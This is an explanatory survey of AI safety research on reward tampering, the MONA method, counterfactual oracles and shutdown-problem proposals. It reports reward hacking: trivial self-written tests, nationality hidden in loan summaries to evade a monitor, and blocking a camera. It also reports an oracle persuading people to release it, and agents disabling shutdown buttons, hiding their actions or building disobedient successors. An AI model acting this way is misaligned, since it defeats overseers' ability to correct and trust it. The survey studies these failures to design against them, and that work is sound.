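The proof assumes that tampering changes all ratings by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. For example, the agent might rewrite the code so that it adds 100 only to the rating for rewriting code. If the agent already rewrote the code a fraction q of the time, rewriting would have an average rating of 100q, compared with 5 for the task, so the agent would learn to tamper if q were more than 5 percent. They suspect that the method can still work if such actions are rare enough at each step, but they don't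 prove it.

They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stores the agent's feedback, and the agent can push or throw the blocks to change it. The table shows how often agents altered their feedback substantially in a task in which they have to unlock a door:

| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
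|---|---|---|
| Reward stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same reward, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward that it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its 6 percent is a rough measure of accidental tampering. Decoupled approval matched that rate when the agent learned by policy gradients, which directly raise the probability of actions with good feedback. With Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26 to 12 percent. The agent with a penalty learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and in 46 percent of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector.

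Most of the improvement in the table came from learning from immediate approval, before any decoupling. These agents still threw the blocks around if they came across them, but had no incentive to seek them out. But the approval came from a neural network trained on the true rewards, so it already contained information about how to do the task. *REALab* (2020), which describes the simulated world, adds that the blocks are less closely tied to the task than people are in real life, which makes tampering less likely.

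### Training on one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply step-by-step approval to language models. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for its immediate reward and for all the rewards that follow. Under MONA, it gets credit for

r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to predict this without observing what the action leads to. The agent can therefore still learn plans with many steps, as long as the overseer can see the point of each step.

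In the two-day example, rewriting the code today earns nothing until tomorrow. The overseer sees no use in the rewrite and gives it 0, so the agent does job A for 5. MONA replaces tomorrow's reward with the overseer's forecast, rather than holding that reward at an assumed value. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has an instrumental control incentive over the current state, reward and approval, but not over later ones. The agent may still try to mislead the overseer about its current action. If rewriting the code gave a reward of 100 in the same step, an agent trained with MONA would learn to rewrite it. Designers therefore have to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge.

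Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments. In the first, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another copy of the model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but did better at solving the actual problem, as judged by separate tests.

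In the second environment, a model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70 percent of the time. Without using nationality, a model could earn at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average.

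MONA reached roughly 0.4, and ordinary training exceeded that. The ordinarily trained model learned to describe English applicants more negatively than Welsh ones so that it could later tell them apart. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged it. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinarily trained model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA-trained model's stayed about the same.

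The third environment is a grid on which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. The agent learned to do this under ordinary training but not under MONA. This became more common when the agent optimised over a longer horizon.

They also built an auction game in which they expected two models with ordinary training to learn to collude. The models sometimes tried collusion but never settled on it, so the game couldn't show whether MONA would have prevented it.

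### The price of using the overseer's foresight

Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent trained with MONA will, almost by definition, get less measured reward than one with ordinary training. In the loan task, the difference of up to 0.6 comes entirely from using nationality, so designers would be glad to give it up. The loss matters more when a good plan looks bad to the overseer. For example, MONA would probably not have taught the Go program AlphaGo to play Move 37, which seemed like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. The three environments don't measure this kind of loss, because the strategies that beat MONA's score in them are all hacks.

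Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy when the overseer's approval equals the true future value of acting optimally. They also prove that if the approval equals the value of letting an expert take over after the current step, the agent does at least as well as the expert. In the grid world, less accurate approval made the agent less reliable at its task. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because people could still detect and fix most reward hacking.

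Basing approval on what actually happens can remove MONA's protection. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model and rewarded the summary if the copy made the right decision. The model again learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, because a tone that swayed the copy earned approval. If the overseer observes all the real outcomes and uses them as ordinary training would, MONA becomes the same as ordinary training.

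Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried replacing the perfect overseer in the grid world with one that had learned from examples. Heath first checked the data that Farquhar and colleagues had released. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5 percent of cases. With MONA and perfect approval, it never did this, and it behaved as intended 99.9 percent of the time. The check confirms the published figures but did not involve an independent training run.

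The learned overseer rated an action by the estimated probability that it would lead to the intended behaviour, minus the estimated probability that it would lead to a hack. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath interprets this result as undertraining, since the run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. The agent may have learned too little to hack or to behave as intended, so the result doesn't show whether a learned overseer would keep a competent agent from hacking.

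### After training

An agent that plans by an explicit rule that leaves out a channel ignores that channel for as long as it uses the rule. Training a neural network only selects behaviour that scored well, so leaving a channel out of training does not guarantee that the network will ignore it after deployment. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes the training incentive for multi-step hacks, but that a model might still pursue them because of a character it acquired in some other way.

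An agent could also learn a hack by accident. Suppose it tidies up the scoring code because the overseer approves of tidying, and the new code happens to give a reward of 100 for a single command. The next day, the agent learns to use that command. Each step is worth taking by itself, so MONA rewards both. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than training that searches for multi-step plans like this one, but the possibility prevents them from proving that MONA rules out any particular class of hacks.

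As Krueger and colleagues found, the algorithm matters as well as the feedback. Uesato and colleagues' Q-learning agent requests feedback on some actions more often than others, and it needs a correction for this. Without the correction, the agent tampered in 19 percent of episodes instead of 12, with the same feedback function.

The best evidence that this kind of training changes behaviour is an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, who started with an agent that always blocked the camera. They used MONA to train it to push in a single box, which took about as many steps as training a new agent. So the method can remove an existing habit as well as avoid creating one. But they tested the agent in the same grid world where they had trained it. Uesato and colleagues also tested their agents in the training tasks, and they leave open whether an agent could still have an incentive to tamper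 outside them. A stronger test would put a trained agent, without further training, in an unfamiliar setting where it could gain by changing how it is scored.

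## A predictor that ignores the effect of its own prediction

An agent that can't modify its scoring code may still raise its score by changing the events that determine that score. Even an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, can do this through the channel of its own answers, because people read them and act on them. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that scoring an oracle on accuracy gives it a reason to make the world more predictable.

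*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it may influence the outcome it predicts. A 2023 review with the same main title distinguishes learning, which fits forecasts to the world, from steering, which changes the world to fit the forecasts.

### A forecast that causes a bank run

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability p that a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, so the actual probability depends on p:

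f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

| Published forecast | Actual chance of a run |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 24.6% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 82.1% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 94.6% |

A forecast is self-fulfilling if f(p) = p, which happens at 10, 60 and 90 percent. The AI could honestly publish any of these, but depositors are much safer if it publishes 10 percent than if it publishes 90.

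Suppose the newspaper scores the AI by squared error, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. This is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster with no influence on the outcome does best by reporting what it believes. With influence, the expected error is

(p − f(p))² + f(p) × (1 − f(p)).

The first term measures how far the forecast is from the event's actual probability, and the second measures how uncertain the event remains. Publishing 10 or 90 percent gives an error of 0 + 0.09 = 0.09. Publishing 100 percent gives 0.003 + 0.051 = 0.054, the lowest error of any forecast. An AI that takes its influence into account therefore announces that a run is certain, and a run follows 94.6 percent of the time.

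The newspaper could instead retrain the AI after each forecast on what happened next. An initial forecast of 50 percent leads to runs 47.6 percent of the time, so retraining lowers the forecast to match, and repeated retraining eventually brings it to 10 percent. If the AI starts at 70 percent, its forecast climbs to 90. Perdomo and colleagues call such a final forecast performatively stable, because it is the best forecast for the outcomes it produces. Taylor and Olah's fixed-point rule sets the same condition, with the forecast as the action A, the run as the channel B and the score as the outcome C. The AI gets no credit for making runs more predictable, but its starting forecast determines whether depositors end up with a 10 or 90 percent chance of a run.

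### An answer that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle, which predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. It works as follows:

1. People ask for the value of a quantity F that a machine can check later, such as whether the bank suffers a run.
2. The oracle gives an answer, o.
3. With a small probability ε, a random device triggers an "erasure", which hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits to see what F turns out to be and scores the answer.
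4. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of 0. Only then do people read the answer.

Let the score be 1 − (F − o)², and let m be the chance of a run when nobody reads a forecast. The oracle's expected reward is

ε × [1 − (o − m)² − m(1 − m)] + (1 − ε) × 0.

Suppose ε is 1 percent and m is 20 percent. An answer of 20 percent earns 0.01 × (1 − 0 − 0.16) = 0.0084. An answer of 100 percent earns 0.01 × (1 − 0.64 − 0.16) = 0.002. An answer of 100 percent would make a run very likely if people read it, but the oracle earns nothing when its answer is read, whether the answer is right or wrong. It therefore answers 20 percent.

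This is Armstrong and O'Rourke's method of making an agent act as if an event will never happen. Here, the event is people reading the oracle's answer. The oracle can't use its answer to change the chance of being read, because a random device outside its influence determines whether people read it.

| How the AI treats its influence | Published forecast | Actual chance of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it in full | 100% | 94.6% |
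| Follows the fixed-point rule | 10%, 60% or 90% | The same as the forecast |
| Predicts as if nobody will read the answer | 20% | 15.8% |

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the counterfactual oracle to prevent a more dramatic danger. They assume that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release the oracle, which could then collect the maximum reward. An ordinary oracle gives that answer. A counterfactual oracle has no reason to, because nobody reads the answer after an erasure, and if there is no erasure, the oracle has already shut down with a reward of 0 by the time anyone reads the answer.

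### When the reading matters

The counterfactual oracle's forecast of 20 percent is wrong once people have read it. The error can be much larger, as Armstrong and O'Rourke found when they trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. In their setup, if investors see a forecast, a company earns 70 percent of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60 percent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 without a forecast therefore earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The correct forecast to publish would have been 10.5, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for erased forecasts but not for published ones.

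Whether this is a fault depends on what people want to know. A bank deciding how much cash to hold the day after publication needs the 15.8 percent figure, but a regulator deciding whether to step in would rather know what happens if nobody reacts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want warnings that turn out false because someone acted on them.

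Sometimes no published forecast can be right. In an example from *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), policy makers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of a wave of Covid-19 cases is above one half. Distancing always prevents the wave, and without it the wave always comes. Any forecast above one half therefore makes the true chance 0, and any other forecast makes it 1. A counterfactual oracle can still answer, because it forecasts what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. If policy makers would do nothing without a forecast, the oracle gives the wave a chance of 1. When they see this forecast, they impose distancing and the wave doesn't come.

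Economists have long known about this difficulty. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a prediction can make it false. In 1954 Modigliani and a colleague used fixed-point theorems to prove that a forecast can be correct even if it affects the outcome. Such a proof requires people's reactions to change continuously with the forecast, but in the Covid example they jump at a forecast of one half.

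Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but makes the oracle choose from a short list of answers they consider safe. The oracle still considers how its answer will affect the outcome. If the list contains only "run" and "no run", it can pick whichever it can more reliably bring about. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend this design for questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it.

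### Few scored answers

A counterfactual oracle learns only from questions where its answer is erased. If the erasure probability ε is 1 percent, people have to ask about 100,000 questions to give it 1,000 scored examples, and they never see those 1,000 answers. To score an erased answer about whether a medical treatment works, they also have to test the treatment without having seen the answer.

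In the discussion *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles*, one participant worried that an oracle with so little feedback would answer almost at random for a long time, and might by chance produce a harmful message that people then read. The many rewards of 0 could also mislead a learning algorithm. Others replied that developers could skip the learning step when there is no erasure, and could train the oracle on past data first.

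Past data can't fully replace erasures, because old patterns may stop holding as the world changes. The random device picks which answers to score after the oracle has given them, so the scored questions are a fair sample of all the questions people ask.

Learning from published answers would supply far more data, but the data would be worse. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. In the paper's worst case, the people in the training sample make the predictions come true and the wider population makes them false, so the predictor looks accurate until it is applied to new people.

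*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes an oracle whose answers are erased only in the model it plans with, so people get every answer. But if they read them all, they never observe the world in which the answer is erased. That is the world the oracle is predicting, so errors in its model of it are hard to find.

### Several oracles

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. If the first oracle expects this, it will predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

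The same thing can happen when two groups use oracles independently. Suppose both ask about the company that would earn 6 without a forecast, and each oracle has its own random device with ε at 1 percent. When one answer is erased, investors still see the other 99 percent of the time. If both oracles forecast x, each is correct about its own erasures when

x = 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6x) + 0.01 × 6,

which gives x ≈ 10.4. Neither oracle gains by raising the company's profit, but together they end up close to the self-fulfilling forecast of 10.5. If a single device erased both answers at once, they would both forecast 6.

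### An oracle that wants something else

The expected-reward calculation assumes that the oracle cares only about its score on the current question. When erasures are rare, even a slight interest in something else can change its answer. In the bank example, answering 100 percent instead of 20 percent lowers the expected reward by only 0.0064. An oracle would therefore answer 100 percent if it valued anything it could achieve through people who read that answer at 0.0065 or more.

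Participants in *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* discussed an oracle that cares about its successors. After it shuts down, an almost identical copy will probably face a similar question, so an oracle that wanted the copy to score well might still try to escape. The reply was that an oracle that follows causal decision theory and values only its current reward has no such motive. This is correct, but designers then have to make sure training produces such an oracle.

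One critic warned that the oracle might also corrupt the automatic scoring system, as the agents in the previous section corrupted their feedback. People can't check an erased answer for signs of this without reading it, which erasing it is meant to prevent. Another participant thought the shutdowns and zero rewards were unnecessary, because developers could train a model on random answers and have the oracle maximise only the direct effect of its answer on its score, with a blank answer as the default. This path-specific objective would depend on how well the model predicts the world after a blank answer.

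### Scoring rules for forecasts that people read

Designers could do without erasures if some scoring rule gave self-fulfilling forecasts the highest reward. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any smooth strictly proper scoring rule and under mild assumptions about how people react, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-fulfilling, unless it gives some outcome zero probability. In the squared-error formula, moving slightly away from a self-fulfilling forecast barely changes the first term but changes the second in proportion to the move. The newspaper's AI therefore scores better by forecasting slightly below 10 percent than by forecasting 10 percent.

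Even weak influence can noticeably distort a forecast. Suppose each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the actual chance by 0.2 points, and the only self-fulfilling forecast is 87.5 percent. An AI scored by squared error does best by publishing 100 percent, which makes the actual chance 90 percent. In simulations with five possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found that the straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast's probabilities and the true ones averaged 0.10.

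For questions with two possible answers, special scoring rules can make the error as small as designers want if they know a limit on the forecaster's influence. But the rewards for accuracy then become extremely uneven. A human expert might stand to gain millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule this accurate has similarly uneven rewards, and that no rule achieves this accuracy for three or more outcomes. Even with two outcomes, the rule would lead the AI to prefer the highest or lowest self-fulfilling forecast, so the newspaper might get a forecast of 90 percent.

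Being correct after publication is also a weak standard. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* shows that a forecaster can always efficiently find calibrated forecasts, even when the forecasts influence the events. Calibrated means that events given a 30 percent chance happen 30 percent of the time. But such forecasts may explain none of the variation in what happens. Suppose people trust a forecaster so much that every event takes on the probability the forecaster publishes. Forecasting 50 percent for everything is then perfectly calibrated but useless. Forecasting only 0 or 100 percent is also calibrated, and it is always right because the forecasts determine what happens.

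### Two predictors in competition

If a prediction affects events only because one person acts on it, that person can ask the predictor what would happen under each action. The prediction then can't change the outcome of a given action, but it can still change which action the person takes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example in which the first action succeeds 50 percent of the time and the second 25 percent. The predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If it is honest, the person takes the first action and the predictor expects a score of −0.69. If it claims that the first action succeeds only 20 percent of the time, the person takes the second, and the predictor expects −0.56 because the second action's outcome is easier to predict.

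Hudson proposes using two predictors and giving each its own score minus the other's. If both are honest about the second action, each scores 0 when the person takes it, so neither gains by steering the person toward it. If one predictor falsely gives 20 percent for the first action, the other honestly gives 50, and the person believes the more favourable prediction, the person takes the first action. The dishonest predictor's expected score is then −0.92 + 0.69 = −0.23. Hudson proves that if both predictors know the true probabilities, then in equilibrium the person takes the best action and both predictors are honest about it. Any symmetric scoring rule that achieves this must be zero-sum.

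Unlike the counterfactual oracle, these predictors describe what will happen when people act on their answers. But while listing actions is practical for a single decision-maker, it is much less so for thousands of depositors who each decide whether to withdraw their money.

### Whether trained predictors steer

Hudson also trained neural networks to advise a simulated decision-maker with eight possible actions. With ordinary scoring, the networks became more accurate about the actions the decision-maker took, but their accuracy about actions in general improved at first and then fell. They were steering the decision-maker towards predictable actions, and its utility stopped rising. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and utility both kept improving. Zero-sum scoring also removed steering that a network had already learned. When the scoring compared two different predictions from the same network,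 it removed this steering faster and more thoroughly than training in which predictions had no effect.

Hudson built the incentive into these networks, since the training algorithm calculated how each prediction would change the decision and adjusted the network accordingly. The experiment shows that predictors steer decisions when training directly rewards them for doing so. Most training doesn't include this calculation, but Hudson lists other ways the same behaviour can arise, including the population-based selection that Krueger and colleagues studied.

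Experiments from 2026 show that predictions and outcomes can affect each other, but they don't isolate a motive to steer. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), researchers asked language models how they would behave in nine evaluations. The models' direct answers were almost uncorrelated with their behaviour (0.04). Fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour taught it to predict itself in some narrow cases, but also changed the behaviour it was predicting, possibly as a side effect of the extra training. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (2026) reports that retraining models on data shaped by their own outputs increased one kind of bias and reduced another, which is hard to explain as a simple drive towards predictability.

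*Machine Spirits* (2026) describes a market in which six language-model agents forecast a price for 50 steps, and the experimenters calculate the price from those forecasts. This market would suit a direct test, which could compare an agent's forecasts when they count toward the price with its forecasts when they don't. Outside the laboratory, the effect of forecasts is harder to separate from other influences. According to *Price as Focal Point* (2026), the best evidence that published market odds are self-fulfilling comes from finance, whereas political donors and the media react to odds, polls and debates at the same time.

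In a comment under *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson doubts that a predictor trained only on cases where its predictions have no effect can behave well where they do have one. A counterfactual oracle is trained only on such cases. The random device helps, because the oracle can't tell, when it answers, whether anyone will read the answer. But if only 1 percent of answers are erased, an oracle that had somehow learned to steer outcomes would lose little reward for it, and training would be slow to correct it.

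## Agents that plan as if the button or update were already settled

A counterfactual oracle answers as if nobody will read its answer. Two recent constructions use a similar pretence for agents that act in the world. In the first, one part of the agent always assumes that people will press a shutdown button, and another always assumes that they won't. In the second, the agent doesn't refuse changes to its goal, but it values its work as if it were going to refuse them.

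### Two subagents with a veto

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, use almost the same two-step model as Soares and colleagues, but their agent contains two subagents. The normal subagent has a utility function u₁ for ordinary work and maximises

E[u₁ | do(button = not pressed), observations].

The shutdown subagent has a utility function u₂ that favours shutting down and maximises

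E[u₂ | do(button = pressed), observations].

The two must agree on every action. If either vetoes an action, the agent takes a default action, such as doing nothing. They can also negotiate and make binding contracts.

Suppose the agent is deciding what kind of robot to build for a half-finished building site. If it does nothing, the site stays slightly unsafe, so a robot that tidies up has some value even to the shutdown subagent.

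| First action | Value to the normal subagent | Value to the shutdown subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing (default) | 0 | 4 |
| Build a robot that obeys the button | 9 | 5 |
| Build a robot that ignores the button | 10 | −1,000 |
| Build an obedient robot and disable the button | 8 | 5 |

The shutdown subagent vetoes the robot that ignores the button. The normal subagent is certain that nobody will press the button, so it sees no benefit in disabling it, and doing so would lower the value of the work by 1. The agent therefore builds the robot that obeys the button and does not disable the button.

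The subagents also bet on the second step. The normal subagent promises to give up control if people press the button, and the shutdown subagent promises to give it up if they don't. Each is certain it will win the bet, so each expects to give up nothing. If people press the button, the shutdown subagent takes over and the agent shuts down.

Everitt noted in a comment that the proposal is closely related to causal indifference, which adds the two expected utilities. In this example the sums are 4, 14, −990 and 13, so causal indifference also selects the obedient robot. But the sum depends on how the designers scale u₂ relative to u₁, while a veto depends only on how each subagent ranks an option against the default.

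The relative weight of the two functions matters again when several options pass both vetoes. Suppose another design is worth 6 to the normal subagent and 8 to the shutdown subagent. Wentworth and Lorell would give the normal subagent most of the bargaining power, so the agent mostly does useful work. A commenter doubted that designers can do this when both sides have a veto, because the shutdown subagent could threaten to veto everything except the design it prefers. If it carried out the threat, the agent would do nothing.

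Wentworth and Lorell consider the choice of default the most important problem their proposal introduces. If the shutdown subagent valued doing nothing at 6, it would veto every robot in the table. Designers therefore need a fairly harmless default and a shutdown function that scores some kinds of work above that default.

### What the interventions add

Bargaining alone doesn't stop an agent from manipulating the button. *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem* (A.H., 2024) examined a bargain between two subagents that lacked the counterfactual element. Wentworth replied that the do() operations were the main missing piece, because they remove the incentive to manipulate the button.

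A dispute in the comments under *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* shows why. One reader imagined three equally likely scenarios. In the first, people press the button, and in the second they don't. Each is worth 0 to both subagents. In the third, the agent gains control of the button, and the outcome is worth 6 to the normal subagent and −6 to the shutdown subagent. The subagents have to decide in advance what to do with the button in the third scenario.

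| Plan for the third scenario | Normal subagent, conditioning | Shutdown subagent, conditioning | Normal subagent, intervening | Shutdown subagent, intervening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button | 0 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Keep it from being pressed | 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

If the subagents condition on the state of the button, both prefer to prevent it from being pressed, because the normal subagent can then count the good scenario among those without a press, and the shutdown subagent no longer has to count it among those with one. If they instead intervene on the button, preventing the press changes nothing for either of them. The reader agreed that the objection had assumed ordinary conditioning.

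Wentworth and Lorell are still less sure of this claim than of their others. They suggest that betting with outsiders who have accurate beliefs about the button might give the agent a motive to manipulate it.

### Bets that both subagents accept

Jessica Taylor pointed out in the discussion that this agent would make bad bets about the button, as a causally indifferent agent does. The veto doesn't prevent these bets, because both subagents make the same mistake.

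Suppose the button works perfectly and there is a 50 percent chance that a person will push it. An outsider sells a ticket for 4 units of money. The ticket pays 10 if the button stays up despite a push or goes down without one. The normal subagent is certain that the button will stay up, so it thinks the ticket will pay if the person pushes. The shutdown subagent is certain that the button will go down, so it thinks the ticket will pay if the person doesn't push. Both value the ticket at 5, so they agree to buy it, but it never pays because the button always works.

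A coauthor replied that a corrigible agent will probably be inefficient in some ways, but had no argument that it must be inefficient in this one. The coauthor suggested adding a third subagent that has accurate beliefs and cares only about making money in the agent's internal betting market. This might correct the agent's probabilities, but the coauthor didn't know whether it would also bring back a motive to influence the button.

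False certainty can also block good investments. For tasks with many steps, Wentworth and Lorell propose one subagent for each time people might first press the button, and one for the case where they never do. A commenter considered an investment that loses 1 now and gains 10 at every later step. A subagent that is certain people will press the button at the second step expects only the loss, so it might veto the investment.

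An author answered that the shutdown function need not count this loss, since u₁ and u₂ can be unrelated. That would save the investment, but it makes u₂ harder to write, because u₂ has to disregard the costs and benefits of ordinary work and still rate some work above doing nothing.

The number of subagents with a veto also grows quickly if designers extend the method to other instructions. Twenty independent yes-or-no instructions have 2²⁰ possible combinations, so they would require more than a million subagents. A commenter thought the proposal plausibly solved the shutdown problem itself, but warned that even a small chance of a veto from each subagent would make a veto almost certain.

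Another objection was that each subagent has a motive to destroy the other to remove its veto. Wentworth and Lorell list this as an open problem, along with how to make the subagents' idea of a "pressed" button match its users' idea.

### A button in a vault

The shutdown subagent prevents the agent from building robots that ignore the button, but it doesn't protect the button. An author confirmed to a commenter that it wouldn't veto the button's removal. If parts from the button raised the last option in the robot example from 8 to 10, both subagents would accept it. Wentworth and Lorell add that the agent wouldn't particularly care if its work killed the operators as a side effect.

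The agent wants an accurate reading of the button, because both subagents have bet all their influence on it and each expects the true reading to be in its favour. An author made this point in reply to a reader who worried that the agent would make copies of itself without the wiring that carries the signal. But another commenter pointed out that the agent might also lock the button in a vault full of sensors, where no person could reach it. That would give both subagents an excellent reading, and neither believes that people affect the button.

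The discussion also returned to whether Holtman's 2019 safety layer already solves the problem. After spending about an hour with the paper, one of the authors concluded that it basically doesn't work. Before the button is pressed, Holtman's agent acts as if it only maximises the normal function, so the author expected it to build successors that resist shutdown. Holtman's defender pointed to a simulation in which the agent could build such successors but doesn't.

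They then discussed a simple test in which the agent builds one of two machines. One makes petrol cars forever, and the other switches to electric cars when people press the button. The author predicted that Holtman's agent would prefer the first machine, whereas the defender had said that the agent would be indifferent between successors that people can stop and ones they can't.

### A task and a decision about updates

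*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) starts from a single goal instead of two. Its method turns almost any goal into one that leads the agent to accept updates, which are changes to the goal that people make through a proper channel. Shutdown counts as an update that changes the goal to shutting down immediately.

Every action has two parts. The agent chooses a task action a, and it also chooses whether to heed any update that arrives while it is acting (i = 1) or refuse it (i = 0). Let Q(s, a, 0) be the total future reward, by the original goal, of doing a in situation s, refusing any update and continuing to pursue that goal. The transformed reward is

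R_C(s, a, i) = Q(s, a, 0) + δ × i,

where δ is a fixed positive bonus. The agent maximises only this immediate reward. Its plans can still be long ones, because the estimate Q already includes the future.

Hudson illustrates the method with a variant of the off-switch game. Suppose a task is worth 10, unplugging the off switch lowers this to 9, and the operator will ask the agent to stop. Let δ be 0.5.

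| Choice | Value by the original goal | Value by the transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task, refuse to stop | 10 | 10 |
| Do the task, heed the request | 0 | 10.5 |
| Unplug the switch, refuse to stop | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the switch, heed any request | 9 | 9.5 |

Under its original goal, the agent does best by doing the task and refusing to stop. If the designers only took away its ability to refuse, it would unplug the switch, because that scores 9 and stopping scores 0. Hudson therefore gives the agent a way to refuse without losing reward. The agent then has no reason to give up reward for any other form of resistance, including forms the designers haven't thought of. The transformation then makes the agent indifferent between refusing and heeding, and the bonus breaks the tie.

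The agent earns the bonus for being willing to stop, even if nobody asks it to. It therefore has no reason to provoke a request, and a larger bonus wouldn't change which task it prefers.

Like utility indifference, the method bases the agent's reward on what it would expect without a shutdown, but the agent can't gain by arranging to be shut down after a bad outcome. In the lottery example, an agent that arranges for the button to be pressed after a loss would still have a losing ticket if it refused to shut down, so the arrangement adds nothing to Q. Designers can also give the reward after the agent chooses an action but before it acts, so that any change the action makes to the agent's beliefs or goal comes too late to affect the reward.

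### The theorem and its conditions

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if, in every situation, the agent's best actions are the same as they would be if its goal were certain to survive any proper update. The theorem is that the transformation makes every "basic" goal corrigible. A goal is basic if its reward doesn't depend directly on which goal the agent has.

If the agent refuses updates, its goal survives anyway, so making the goal certain to survive doesn't change Q(s, a, 0). Since the bonus is also constant, the ranking of actions stays the same.

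The theorem also states that until the first update request, the transformed agent serves the original goal as well as an agent that pursues it directly. This part requires an action to have the same effects on the rest of the world whatever the agent's goal. The condition fails if people inspect the agent's goal and treat the agent differently because of it. Hudson expects that this would usually help the transformed agent, because people are more willing to cooperate with a corrigible one.

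The definition doesn't require the agent to preserve the switch. Hudson notes that the method doesn't discourage an agent from preventing updates if it loses nothing by doing this, so designers have to ensure that the agent would lose something by disrupting the channel. If parts from the switch were worth 3 to the task, unplugging it would be worth 12, and the transformed agent would unplug it. This would still count as corrigible, since the agent would want the parts even if its goal were certain to survive.

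The agent must also estimate that it would lose nothing by refusing. Suppose it expects that if it refused a request, people would cut its power, which would lower the value of the task from 10 to 6. If it could prevent requests by hiding what it is doing, and hiding lowered the task's value by only 1, it would value hiding at 9 and therefore hide. It would do this even though it will heed every request, because Q describes a world in which it refuses. A jammed shutdown button creates a similar motive, as an earlier section described.

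### Passing the property on

The basic transformation doesn't cover other agents that the agent builds. In the robot example, Q is 9 for the obedient robot and 10 for the one that ignores the button, so the agent builds the second. Hudson's extended version lets an agent refuse updates to every agent it creates, and to every agent that those create in turn. The possibility of an update then no longer lowers the obedient robot's estimated value.

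An obedient robot may still be more expensive to build, so Hudson adds a penalty for creating agents that lack the property. The penalty must exceed the most the agent could gain by creating one. If that gain is 1, a penalty of 2 lowers the value of building the disobedient robot from 10 to 8, and the agent builds the obedient one.

The penalty works only if the designers know which actions create such agents. Hudson warns that an agent would accept a loss up to the size of its gain to avoid the penalty on a technicality. It might, for example, build a disobedient machine that doesn't meet the designers' definition of an agent. Wentworth and Lorell's method works without a list of forbidden actions, because the shutdown subagent judges each machine by what it would do after the button is pressed, but it needs a u₂ that describes a good shutdown, which Hudson's method doesn't require.

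### Learning to accept updates

In practice, designers can't calculate Q exactly. Hudson has a neural network learn it alongside the agent's policy. If the designers use the same estimate for heeding and refusing, heeding scores δ more, however inaccurate the estimate is.

Once the agent stops refusing updates, it stops producing evidence about what happens when it refuses. Steps on which no update arrives still help, since accepting and refusing then have the same results. For steps on which an update does arrive, Hudson suggests that the system could reject it with a small probability. This resembles a counterfactual oracle's random erasures, but the agent would occasionally ignore a genuine request.

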